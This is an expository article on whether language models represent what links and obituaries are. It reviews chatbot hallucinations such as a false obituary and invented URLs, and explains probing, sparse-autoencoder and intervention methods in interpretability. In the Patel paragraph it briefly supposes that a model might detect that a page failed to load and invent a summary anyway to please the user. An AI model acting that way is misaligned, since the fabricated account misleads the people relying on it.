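# Whether language models represent what a hyperlink or an obituary is

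## A false obituary, a false link and the question they raise

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on these models and can write about nearly anything. Some of what they write is presented as fact, sometimes with a footnote or web address, but corresponds to nothing real. Researchers call such errors hallucinations.

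Chatbots have supplied hyperlinks to pages that never existed and reported the deaths of living people. These errors raise the question of what models learn from the many links and obituaries in the internet text they are trained on. A model may learn only how links and obituaries look and which words occur near them, or it may also form internal states that represent the page a link leads to or the death an obituary reports. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside models, has methods for investigating which is the case.

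### The Hanff case

One early incident involved both a false report of a death and a false link. Alexander Hanff, a computer scientist who works on privacy, had avoided ChatGPT after its release in late 2022. He tried it in early 2023, after a colleague posted an exchange in which the chatbot had made up details about that colleague. Hanff's account in The Register, *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (2023), lists his prompts in order.

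Hanff first asked ChatGPT who Alexander Hanff was, and it returned four paragraphs. The first three summarised his career fairly well but said he was born in London in 1971, when he was born in a different year at the other end of the country. According to the fourth, he had died in 2019. Hanff asked how he had died, and ChatGPT replied that public reports of the death gave no cause. When he asked how it knew of the death and what the media had reported, it cited coverage in reputable news outlets. Hanff had written for some of those outlets and knew many of their journalists, so he would very likely have heard about a report of his death. Finally, he asked for a link to the obituary in The Guardian, expecting that ChatGPT would be unable to support the story. It produced a web address for an article that had never existed.

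Hanff then spent days searching online for a possible source of the story and found no article that stated or hinted that he had died. Other people who asked ChatGPT about him got much the same answer, including the claim that several outlets had published obituaries.

He adds that ChatGPT stopped reporting his death after several people told it he was alive. Their corrections probably did not change its answers in the way he supposes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that a language model begins each conversation in the same state, with no memory of earlier ones. OpenAI may have changed the model, or the new answers may be due to chance, since a chatbot's replies to the same question vary.

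Hanff called the replies lies and wondered whether ChatGPT was protecting itself from exposure. But a speaker lies only if they believe that what they are saying is false, and the conversation contains no evidence that ChatGPT did. A system with no record of whether Hanff was alive, or with a mistaken record that he was dead, could have produced the same replies.

### The explanation from obituaries

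A columnist for the British magazine Prospect asked a group of friends to have ChatGPT write their biographies. Some of them got glowing accounts of their lives that ended in an untimely death. The columnist offered a simpler explanation, that "many biographies appear in the form of obituaries". A program that has learned what biographies look like will therefore sometimes end one with a death.

The columnist explained other errors the same way, writing that such systems are "optimised for plausibility, not accuracy". The columnist has only a bachelor's degree but had taught at Harvard and MIT, and ChatGPT added a master's (usually from Harvard) or a doctorate from MIT. It gave several computer scientists Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel prize in their subject, and gave nearly everyone a spouse and two children. Biographies online tend to describe successful people who are happy to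 mention their families, and the invented details follow that pattern. ChatGPT also invents footnotes because the academic writing it imitates contains them.

This explains most of Hanff's exchange without assuming that the model lied, since each reply only has to fit the text before it. The biography of an established professional turns into an obituary. Once the conversation mentions a death, press coverage of it is likely to come next, and a fitting reply to a request for The Guardian's obituary is something that looks like a Guardian web address.

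The explanation is plausible, but neither Hanff nor the columnist tested it, for instance by making a comparison with professions whose members seldom get obituaries. It also addresses only which text is likely. A model could write that Hanff had died because the words that describe his career often appear near "died", or because it sorts people into the living and the dead and has put him in the wrong group. Hanff would have read the same paragraph in either case. Three paragraphs of the replies got his career mostly right, so the model had retained something about him in particular.

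In one of the columnist's anecdotes, ChatGPT described a recently divorced friend as married with two children. When the columnist challenged this, ChatGPT replied that the friend had announced her divorce on her blog in 2019. The columnist concluded that ChatGPT knows nothing about her and only constructs plausible sentences. That may be right, since the challenge could have suggested the divorce. But ChatGPT might also have retained information about the divorce from its training text and left it out of the first biography.

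The columnist's conclusion resembles the argument that a language model cannot really know anything because all it does is predict sequences. The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein reject that argument because it infers how a system reaches its goal from what the goal is. Evolution selects for reproductive success, yet humans came to track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Keeping track of who is dead might similarly help a language model predict text about people. Herrmann and Levinstein call this sort of truth-tracking only a live hypothesis, and they allow that models may turn out to have nothing inside them that deserves to be called belief.

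### What happens between prompt and reply

Answering the question requires looking at how a model turns a prompt into a reply. The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token becomes a list of numbers, which passes through a long series of layers. At each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small neural network, the feed-forward layer, transforms the result. The model uses the last token's list at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In Herrmann and Levinstein's example, a good model given "New Orleans is in" assigns a high probability to "Louisiana" and a low one to "banana". To write a reply, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

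In the main phase of training, developers feed the model the beginnings of passages and adjust its parameters slightly each time to raise the probability of the token that came next. A later phase, fine-tuning, shifts the model toward answers that human raters prefer. Neither phase checks whether a web address works, and neither does the loop that generates the reply. A chatbot can open a page only if its developers have attached a browsing tool.

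Researchers call the lists of numbers activations, or hidden states. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of a layer as an addition:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Here h_ℓ is a token's activations after layer ℓ. Each layer adds to a running total, so what one layer contributes can remain for later layers to use.

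A neuron is a single number among the activations, usually inside a feed-forward layer. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, but many respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers therefore also look for features, which are directions in activation space that correspond to some property of the text or its subject. If φ is such a direction and h is the activation vector at a given token, the projection φ·h measures how strongly the feature is present there. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once.

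A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind computes ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activations, W and b are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and g turns the result into a prediction, such as the probability that the person named in a sentence is dead. The probe receives only h, not the prompt. If it predicts well on examples outside its training set, the property is decodable. Researchers can also intervene by changing the activations while the model runs and checking whether the output changes.

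These tools are necessary because, as Barez and colleagues stress, two models with identical inputs and outputs may work in radically different ways, one through features that hold up in new situations and the other through brittle shortcuts. For example, two models might correctly answer whether each of a thousand famous people is alive. One has retained something about each person's death, while the other goes by year of birth and how often the past tense follows the name. Their answers would match until someone asked about a centenarian who is still living, or a singer who died young last year.

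### Three questions about links and obituaries

The question whether a model "represents" links or obituaries runs together several things that may have different answers.

| What the model might represent | Links | Obituaries |
|---|---|---|
| The type of text | This string looks like a web address | This passage reads like a death notice |
| The kind of thing | A link leads to a page | An obituary implies a death |
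| The particular fact | This page exists | This person is dead |

A language model that had learned only the features of different types of text could produce Hanff's Guardian link. News sites build their addresses in regular ways, and a model that has learned the pattern can assemble a new address without computing anything about whether the page exists.

To represent what a hyperlink or an obituary is, a model would have to represent what follows from it. If a chatbot cannot open the page a link leads to, it has nothing to summarise. In May 2024 Nilay Patel, editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT the address of one of his own articles and asked for a summary. The site blocks ChatGPT's browsing tool, as the software developer Willison (2024) explains in *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, and the chatbot invented the whole summary. A model would behave this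 way if it treated an address only as a string of suggestive words. It might also behave this way if it detected the failure but wrote a summary anyway, because fine-tuning had favoured replies that give users what they asked for. An obituary implies that its subject cannot give a lecture next month. ChatGPT's answers to Hanff were consistent with this on the surface. After reporting a death, it answered questions about the cause and the coverage as one would about a dead man.

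A model can wrongly deny a particular death as well as invent one. In *i asked chatgpt what day dick cheney*, the newsletter writer abernathyroad (2025) reproduces a conversation of 5 November 2025 in which ChatGPT denied that Dick Cheney, the former US vice-president, had died. The user pasted in the address of the New York Times report, which contains the previous day's date and the words "dick-cheney-dead". ChatGPT replied that an error had prevented it from opening the link and that there was no credible evidence of the death. This is a single unverified transcript, and the death was probably too recent to have entered the model's training text. Still, the replies sounded as sure here, where the death and the address were real, as they did in Hanff's case, where both were invented. Theories of reference disagree on the separate question of whether a model's words refer to a page or a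 death at all.

### Three tests for "represents"

An old idea in philosophy is that a thing represents whatever it carries information about, as smoke carries information about fire and a thermometer about temperature. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects this idea to probes, which researchers use to look for such information. Its example is Othello-GPT, a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Researchers can decode the state of the board from the model's activations.

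Many philosophers require more than information for representation. Harding, writing in 2023 about linguistic properties such as grammatical number, also required that the model use the information for its task and that the activations be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the last condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. Herrmann and Levinstein find it redundant for their purposes, since a model that can mark claims as true can also mark a false one as true. They require a belief-like state to be accurate, to stay coherent when a sentence is rephrased or combined with others, to take the same form across subject matters, and to be used by the model.

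For links and obituaries, these demands reduce to three tests of increasing strictness. A model passes the *decoding test* if a probe can read the property from its activations better than word associations alone would allow. This comparison is needed because, as *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes, a probe learns from labelled examples and may pick up irrelevant correlations in them. A probe for death could do well by detecting old-fashioned first names. To guard against this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones, a difference they call selectivity. Or they can follow *Conditional probing* (2021) and measure only what the activations add to a baseline. A natural baseline here is a static word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector computed from the words that appear near it.

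The *intervention test* asks whether changing the property inside the model changes the output as it should. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate it with grammar. After the word "People" a model will favour "are" over "is", and if researchers edit its representation of "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely. A more drastic method is to delete the property. If w is the direction that a probe has found, researchers replace the activations h by

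h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes everything that lies along w, and then see what the model can no longer do. For a person's death, a successful edit from "dead" to "alive" should turn "was" into "is" and put an end to talk of funerals, while the person's profession and birthplace stay as they were. A null result is harder to read. Barez and colleagues caution that unchanged behaviour does not prove the information idle, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere.

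The *rewording test* checks whether the internal state follows the fact when the wording varies. "She died in 2019", "her widower" and "the late chairwoman" should all produce the same reading. The reading should not mark a living journalist who writes obituaries as dead, however often words about death appear near the name. For links, it should distinguish a clumsy address that works from a well-formed one that never worked.

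Some promising probes have already failed this last test. Azaria and Mitchell reported in 2023 that they could tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. Their statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. Herrmann and Levinstein showed that the probes were detecting something other than truth. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

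### Why one pass does not bring the next

*Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, calls what one may infer from a successful probe "less obvious" than the success itself. A model's activations can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) demonstrates this directly with a probe for true and false statements. It split the probe into sparse-autoencoder features and disabled different sets to see which altered the model's behaviour. The features that best matched the probe's direction were often not the ones that did. When features were selected by how active they were as well as by their match, disabling them flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as when they were selected by match alone. So a probe for death could be highly accurate and still detect something that has little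 effect on whether the model writes "is" or "was".

Nor does accuracy show that a probe will survive rewording. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why with a small piece of arithmetic. Let T be 1 when the property of interest is present and 0 when it is absent, and let N do the same for some nuisance that tends to accompany it. Take T to be "this person is dead" and N to be "this passage reads like an obituary". Now compare two scores:

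s₁ = T  and  s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Both scores rank every dead person above every living one, so both are perfect by the usual measure. But s₂ also changes when someone rewrites the passage in the style of an obituary without changing whether the person is alive or dead.

Klein found the effect in real probes. One group was trained to score restaurant reviews for service quality, using reviews in which opinions of service and food mostly agreed. Klein then tested the probes on reviews edited to change only the opinion of the food. On one of the two models, among probes statistically as accurate as the best one, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, depending on the probe. Training on reviews in which the two opinions were independent removed most of the systematic error. That remedy may be hard to apply to deaths, because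 a death and the language of death notices seldom appear separately in ordinary text, and someone has to construct the exceptions.

A successful intervention does not close this gap either. Suppose a model's choice between "is" and "was" depends on a feature for obituary style. Researchers can make "was" more likely by strengthening the feature and "is" more likely by suppressing it. The feature is decodable, the model uses it, and on ordinary biographies editing it has the same effect as editing a record of deaths would. But a newspaper's mistaken obituary of a living person would activate the feature as strongly as a genuine obituary.

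## Neurons and features that respond to web addresses and death notices

The obituary-style feature in that example is hypothetical, but researchers have found many real neurons and features that respond to a particular kind of text, such as French prose, patents or computer code. In sparse probing, researchers choose a property and search for the few neurons that best predict it. With a sparse autoencoder, they extract many features first and then work out what each one responds to. With either method, researchers need further tests to tell whether a neuron or feature responds to how a passage looks or to what it is about.

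### Searching for single neurons

An ordinary probe can draw on every neuron in a layer. A k-sparse probe can use at most k of them:

ŷ = g(w·a + b), with no more than k nonzero numbers in w

Here a is the list of activations of the neurons in one feed-forward layer. With k = 1, the probe amounts to a threshold on a single neuron. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used this method on seven open models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all small by present standards. They probed for over 100 properties in ten categories, from parts of speech to facts about people. Trying every set of k neurons would take too long, so they ranked the neurons and fitted the probe to the top ones. One ranking used the difference in a neuron's average activation between examples with and without the property.

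Each probe's score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision, the share of flagged examples that have the property, and R is recall, the share of examples with the property that the probe flags. Averaged over all models and properties, the top-ranked neuron in the best layer scored 0.83, compared with 0.57 for a random neuron.

Some of the clearest results concerned types of text. The models were trained on sources such as Wikipedia, legal opinions, patents and the code-sharing site GitHub, and Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on text from one source or in one language. One neuron responded to the word "return" in Go but not in the many other programming languages that use it. Setting such neurons to zero made the model's predictions worse on the matching text and hardly changed them elsewhere. Disabling one neuron raised the prediction error on French by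 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

The categories included HTML, the markup language used to write web pages and links. Among the nine code languages, accuracy was lowest for HTML and the related language XML, probably because their files contain a lot of ordinary prose.

The study found neurons that may help produce web addresses, although it did not probe for addresses. These neurons are active on punctuation at the end of a sentence, and they make most capitalised tokens more likely to come next and most lowercase ones less likely. The lowercase tokens they promote most are words like "amazon" and "wordpress", so Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the neurons also help construct URLs. In an address, a dot often comes just before the name of a site, so a neuron that responds to dots could help produce a well-formed address without carrying any information about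 links or pages.

### Neurons for being alive

Gurnee and colleagues probed language models for properties including whether a person is alive. They took people's names from the database Wikidata and found 6,000 passages that mentioned them, half about living people. They cut each passage off at the name and gave the probe only the activations at the surname, since first names can reveal properties such as gender. No name appeared more than three times, which made it harder for a neuron to score well by responding to one famous person. In the largest model, they found individual neurons that distinguished living people from dead ones.

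This result leaves the decoding test inconclusive. Each example included up to 128 tokens, and the words before the name could include "the late" or a nineteenth-century date. The researchers compared their probes with random neurons but not with static word embeddings, so the neurons may reflect associations between words.

Their results for athletes show how a label can mislead. Probes on athletes' names found neurons for particular sports, but the tokens that activated these neurons most included all sorts of words about the sport. The ice hockey neuron seemed to be a neuron for Canada. A neuron that distinguishes living people from dead ones might similarly respond to anything contemporary.

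In the intervention test, Gurnee and colleagues had the model classify people by gender, occupation and whether they were alive, then disabled individual neurons to see whether its answers got worse. They report a "very limited effect". The model may have worked out the fact in an earlier layer, so that the neuron only responds to the result, or other neurons may carry the same information.

### From neurons to features

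Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to fetch a page. Anyone who tested it only on HTTP requests might think it responds specifically to web-related text.

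The usual explanation is superposition, which lets a model represent more properties than it has neurons by spreading each property over several neurons and using each neuron for several properties. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons that respond to "social security" and to many other phrases. The sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

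Researchers use sparse autoencoders to undo this mixing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) applied the method to small models, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. The autoencoder takes an activation vector x and computes how active each feature is:

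f_i(x) = max(0, e_i·x + b_i)

It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of the features' directions d_i, plus a constant c:

x̂ = c + Σ f_i(x) d_i

Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term measures how far the rebuilt vector is from the original. The second grows with the total activity of the features, so it pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets its weight. Multiplying by the length of d_i stops the autoencoder from reducing the second term by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to compensate. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the same combination of reconstruction and sparsity. Some newer designs enforce sparsity directly by keeping only the K largest activations or setting to zero any below a learned threshold (*LangFIR*, 2026).

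Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. In all three, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Since the reconstruction missed up to 35% of the variance, a property without its own feature may still be present in the model.

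### What the labels are worth

The training objective does not refer to meaning, so researchers label a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, often the top 20, and describing what they have in common, or having another language model do so. *Position* (2025) defines an interpretable feature as one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. A list of top passages cannot establish this. In one search by Gurnee and colleagues, 16 of a neuron's top 20 examples were German words beginning with "Schönhe", but the neuron also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

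Automatic labels can also be plainly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that picked out places in Italy almost perfectly but was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Bricken and colleagues tested a feature for Arabic script much more thoroughly. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share rose from 25% where the feature was weakly active to 98% where it was strongly active. When they disabled the feature, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. They also fixed the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued a list of numbers, and the output changed in a way consistent with a feature for Arabic script.

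The intervention was necessary because an autoencoder, like a probe, can pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

A feature for web addresses could be tested the same way, since a simple program can recognise an address from its characters. But the program also accepts addresses that don't lead to a page, so the test could confirm only that the feature tracks the format.

### Telling the format from the concept

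Researchers need passages that contain the format or the concept, but not both, to test whether a feature labelled "URL" or "death" represents more than a kind of text.

| Passage contains | Links | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Both format and concept | A working web address | A death notice |
| The concept only | "The page it takes you to", with no address nearby | A news report, a poem of mourning, a sentence in French about someone who died |
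| The format only | A file path full of dots and slashes | A mock death notice for a discontinued biscuit |

A feature that detects the format would respond to the file path and the mock notice, while one that represents the concept would respond to the poem and to "the page it takes you to".

Steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes, could also help show whether a "death" feature stands for death or for the format of a death notice. Suppose researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes a letter to a friend. If the feature stands for death, the letter should turn to someone's death and still read like a letter. If it stands for the format, the letter may turn into a death notice.

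None of the features described in this section is specifically for obituaries, deaths or hyperlinks, so the evidence is by analogy. Autoencoders with millions of features may well contain some, and they may be listed on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes features with automatically generated descriptions. But a label alone would not be enough to tell which rows of the table they respond to.

Templeton and colleagues report features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond both to code with security vulnerabilities and to abstract discussion of such vulnerabilities. This is the most encouraging analogy, because a web address and a remark about where a link leads differ in much the same way. They also found that many features respond to the same concept in several languages and in images, although they had trained the autoencoders only on text. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, is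 active on photographs as well as descriptions, which no surface pattern in the wording could explain.

These features respond to a concept across formats, but it is less clear that they stay inactive when the concept is absent. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, objects that most of the text that activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature has nothing to do with the bridge, so naming a feature after its strongest examples gives "a false sense of security". A reply to the post points out that removing weak activations still hurts a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones. A "death" feature might be accurate when strongly active but also respond weakly to hospitals, churches and flowers.

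Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that clearly failed the test across languages. They trained probes to detect the phrase "living room" using features from Gemma 2, an open model from Google. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). One feature had an AUC of 0.99 in English, so it would have looked like a feature for living rooms if they had tested only English. Its AUC fell to 0.64 when they translated the passages into French. When they tried the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was more active on the English than on any translation, and it did not respond to the French at all.

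Even neurons for text types do not match human categories exactly. Gurnee and colleagues' French neuron also responds to French names in non-French text, and many of their code neurons are inactive on comments inside code.

### Features that miss some cases

If a "death" feature does not respond to a poem of mourning, the model may still represent the death through another feature. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption* and trace it to the sparsity term in the training objective.

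Feature absorption occurs when one property implies another, as being a GitHub address implies being a web address. Suppose a model represents "web address" by a direction u and "GitHub" by a direction v, both of length 1 and at right angles. On a GitHub address, the activations contain u + v. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A single feature along u + v, which has length √2, can rebuild the same vector with a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a GitHub feature that includes the "web address" direction, together with a "web address" feature that is inactive on GitHub addresses.

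Chanin and colleagues found a case of absorption in a small version of Gemma 2. One feature responded to most words that start with S but not to "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead, and disabling it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than disabling any other feature. Once they removed the "starts with S" direction from the "short" feature, disabling that feature no longer had a significant effect, so it had carried the information about the letter. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Changing the number of features or the degree of sparsity did not eliminate it.

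Bricken and colleagues had already noticed similar gaps. Their Arabic feature missed some instances of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic feature was active in exactly those places. Before concluding that a model does not connect a poem with death, researchers would have to examine the other features active on the poem, or train a plain probe on the full activations.

### Plain probes do about as well

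Kantamneni and colleagues compared probes trained on selected autoencoder features with probes trained directly on the model's activations. They tested both on 113 classification tasks, using held-back data to choose the best method for each task. With plentiful data, a feature-based probe was chosen on 14 tasks, but including such probes among the options slightly lowered average performance on new examples. Including them brought no average gain when data were scarce or when one class was much rarer than the other. Feature-based probes also often did worse than plain ones when the test passages differed from the training passages, for example in language. This weakens the case for using them in the format-versus-concept test, which depends on such changes.

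Features can still help researchers see what a probe has picked up. In a task of telling human writing from ChatGPT text, one feature reached an AUC of 0.82 although it responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT examples more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. The researchers found the same flaw with a plain probe by checking which tokens activated it most. A collection of obituaries could contain similar giveaways, such as a pair of years in brackets after the name.

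## Decoding when historical figures died

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave language models the names of historical figures, such as Cleopatra, Dante Alighieri and Carl Sagan, and used a probe to predict each person's year of death from the models' activations. The input contained only a name, so the probe could not have picked up the layout of a death notice. The probe did well, and they concluded that the models had learned something about the world as well as about text. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, ran the same kind of probe on static word embeddings, which contain only word associations, and recovered much of the same information.

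### From a name to a year

Gurnee and Tegmark used the names of 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and AD 2000. They kept up to 350 of the most famous people who died in each decade, using Wikidata entry numbers as a rough measure of fame. They ran each name through a model and saved the activations at the name's last token, where the model can have combined the parts of the name. They saved these activations from every layer of Meta's three Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and of six smaller open models from the Pythia family.

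Their probe is a ridge regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. Let A be a table of activations with one row per person, and let y be the list of their years of death. The probe's weights are

ŵ = argmin_w ‖y − Aw‖² + λ‖w‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀy

and its predictions are ŷ = Aŵ. The first term is the squared error on the training names. The second grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets how much it counts. Some such penalty is necessary because a probe on Llama-2 has between 4,096 and 8,192 weights and could otherwise memorise accidents of the training names. Gurnee and Tegmark tuned λ on the training names and then tested the probe on new ones.

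They measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation in years of death that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a person's true year of death, ŷᵢ is the predicted year, and ȳ is the average true year across everyone. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for guessing that average every time, and negative for anything worse.

In layers 60% of the way through the models, R² was 0.79 for the smallest Llama-2, 0.80 for the middle one and 0.84 for the largest. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. A nonlinear probe did hardly any better. Adding a question about the person's death to the prompt made little difference, but putting ten random tokens before the name made the predictions clearly worse.

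This dataset includes only people who have died, so the probe estimates when they died and does not need to distinguish the dead from the living. Other researchers have tested that distinction separately.

### The argument for a model of time

Gurnee and Tegmark asked whether language models learn "an enormous collection of superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the real world. They ran similar experiments on places, artworks and news headlines, and took the combined results as evidence that models learn such representations.

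They also described a way in which they could be wrong. A model might have only a set of yes-or-no features, one for each country or, in the case of deaths, one for each century. Let c_k be 1 if a person belongs to century k and 0 otherwise, and let m_k be the year in the middle of that century. A probe could then compute

ŷ = Σ m_k c_k

and predict sensible years, even if nothing in the model put the seventeenth century before the eighteenth. The order would be in the weights m_k, which the probe learned from the researchers' labels.

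To check this, they removed one century at a time from the probe's training data and tested the probe on people who had died in that century. A probe that relied on separate century features would have no useful weight for the missing one. They measured each person's error as the share of all predictions that were closer to the true year than that person's own prediction, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, this error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119.

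Gurnee and Tegmark called their tests of this kind weak evidence, because the features might not follow the boundaries they had chosen. For example, a feature for the Renaissance would cover parts of several centuries. A probe that learned that feature's weight from people who died in the 1400s and 1500s could place someone who died in the 1600s reasonably well.

They also found single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe and which tracked dates fairly well by themselves. They considered these neurons very strong evidence that the model had learned and used temporal features, since the neurons came from ordinary training without date labels. When they fixed one of these neurons in Llama-2-7B at different values while the model completed a sentence saying when a famous song, film or book was written, the predicted decade changed.

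That experiment passes a version of the intervention test for release dates, but Gurnee and Tegmark did not repeat it for years of death. The neuron may respond to something other than dates, such as recent popular culture. When they set it to zero, most of the ten predictions that worsened the most were of the next word in a song or album title.

The cognitive scientist Marcus, in *muddles about models*, had little doubt about the results but rejected the argument, because "correlations aren't causal, semantic models". This objection applies to any probe, however accurate. A more specific way to assess the result is to estimate how accurate a probe could be with very little information about time.

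### Six deaths in two centuries

Suppose a probe can decode only the century in which a person died. For six people who died in 1605, 1650, 1695, 1805, 1850 and 1895, it would predict 1650 for the first three and 1850 for the other three.

Its errors are 45, 0, 45, 45, 0 and 45 years, and their squares add up to 8,100. The average year of death is 1750, and the squared distances from it add up to 68,100. So

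R² = 1 − 8,100 / 68,100 ≈ 0.88

This score is higher than that of any Llama-2 model, but the probe's output does not show who died first within either century.

The effect is stronger with real data because the figures span nearly 3,000 years. Deaths spread evenly over one century have a standard deviation of about 29 years. Barenholtz used nearly two-thirds of the figures in one comparison, and their years of death had a standard deviation of 482. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, so differences within centuries make up only about (29/482)², or 0.4%, of the total variance. Barenholtz measured the same share on the test figures and found that a predictor given each person's century would have an R² of 1.00 after rounding. A predictor told only whether each person died before 500, from 500 to 1400, or after 1400 would have an R² of 0.80, the same as the middle Llama-2 model.

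R² therefore gives almost no information about whether a model can order deaths within a century. Two other measures are more useful. The first is the median error in years, which is about 25 for guesses at the middle of the correct century if deaths are spread evenly. The second is the correlation between predicted and true years after subtracting each century's average from both. This correlation is 0 if the predictions contain no linear information about the order within centuries.

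### The same probe on word associations

Barenholtz, a psychologist at Florida Atlantic University, applied ridge regression to three static embeddings, GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText. GloVe represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. For a full name, Barenholtz averaged the vectors of its words.

R² was 0.42 for Word2Vec, 0.50 for GloVe and 0.57 for fastText on the names Gurnee and Tegmark used, with the same training and test sets. Word associations thus account for about half the variation in years of death, even though the probe never receives any text about the people.

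In a smaller analysis of 194 figures, Barenholtz looked for the words that might make this possible. Names of people born early had vectors close to "ancient", "greek" and "mythology", and those of people born later were close to "industrial" and "revolution". A name's similarity to "modern" minus its similarity to "ancient" correlated with year of birth at 0.63, which was enough to put the figures in rough order.

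Llama-2 still did much better than the averaged word vectors, but part of the gap may come from ambiguous names. The word "Washington" has the same vector in "George Washington" as in "Washington Irving". Barenholtz therefore also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which has separate vectors for words and for entities, the people and things with Wikipedia articles. The entity vectors are also static, but each belongs to a specific person or thing. The table shows the results for the 4,707 test figures who have an entity vector.

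| What the probe receives | R² | Median error in years | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 175 | 0.04 |
| fastText, averaged over the name | 0.62 | 160 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.65 | 150 | 0.07 |
| Wikipedia2Vec vector for the person | 0.80 | 109 | 0.14 |
| Pythia-2.8B activations | 0.74 | 124 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B activations | 0.82 | 84 | 0.12 |

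The entity vectors did better than Pythia, and their R² was statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2's. None of the methods ordered people well within a century. The highest correlation within a century was 0.14, which corresponds to about 2% of the variation.

The median errors are also large. For Llama-2, the median was 84 years, whereas always guessing the middle of the correct century would give about 25. A typical prediction falls in the right century or the one next to it, which is close enough to separate Dante from Carl Sagan but too imprecise to date a particular death accurately.

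The comparison gives the entity vectors two advantages: the person is already identified, whereas Llama-2 has to identify them from the name, and the vectors come from Wikipedia, which is also the source of the data. Barenholtz claims only that fixed associations can account for most of the probe's success once the right person is identified, not that Llama-2 works the same way as the vectors.

Llama-2 clearly passes the decoding test if the baseline is the associations of the words in a person's name, but not if it is the associations of the person.

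### What the language models share with static vectors

Two methods can reach similar scores using different information, so Barenholtz also measured how much of the information in the activations was already in the static vectors. To do this, Barenholtz fitted a linear map from the static vectors to the activations, subtracted the map's predictions from the activations, and trained a new probe on the remainder.

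For Llama-2-7B, R² fell from 0.78 to between 0.29 and 0.33, depending on the embedding. Removing an equal amount of variance in random directions made almost no difference. Most of the information the original probe used was therefore predictable from word associations.

The activations and the static vectors seem to share mainly information about the century. When Barenholtz subtracted everything that a century label could predict, the activations lost less than 4% of their variance, but R² fell to 0.01 or lower. A new probe could still order people within centuries very weakly, with a correlation of 0.13. The correlation fell to 0.03 after Barenholtz also subtracted what the static vectors could predict beyond the century, so even this weak ordering came mostly from information that the static vectors also contained.

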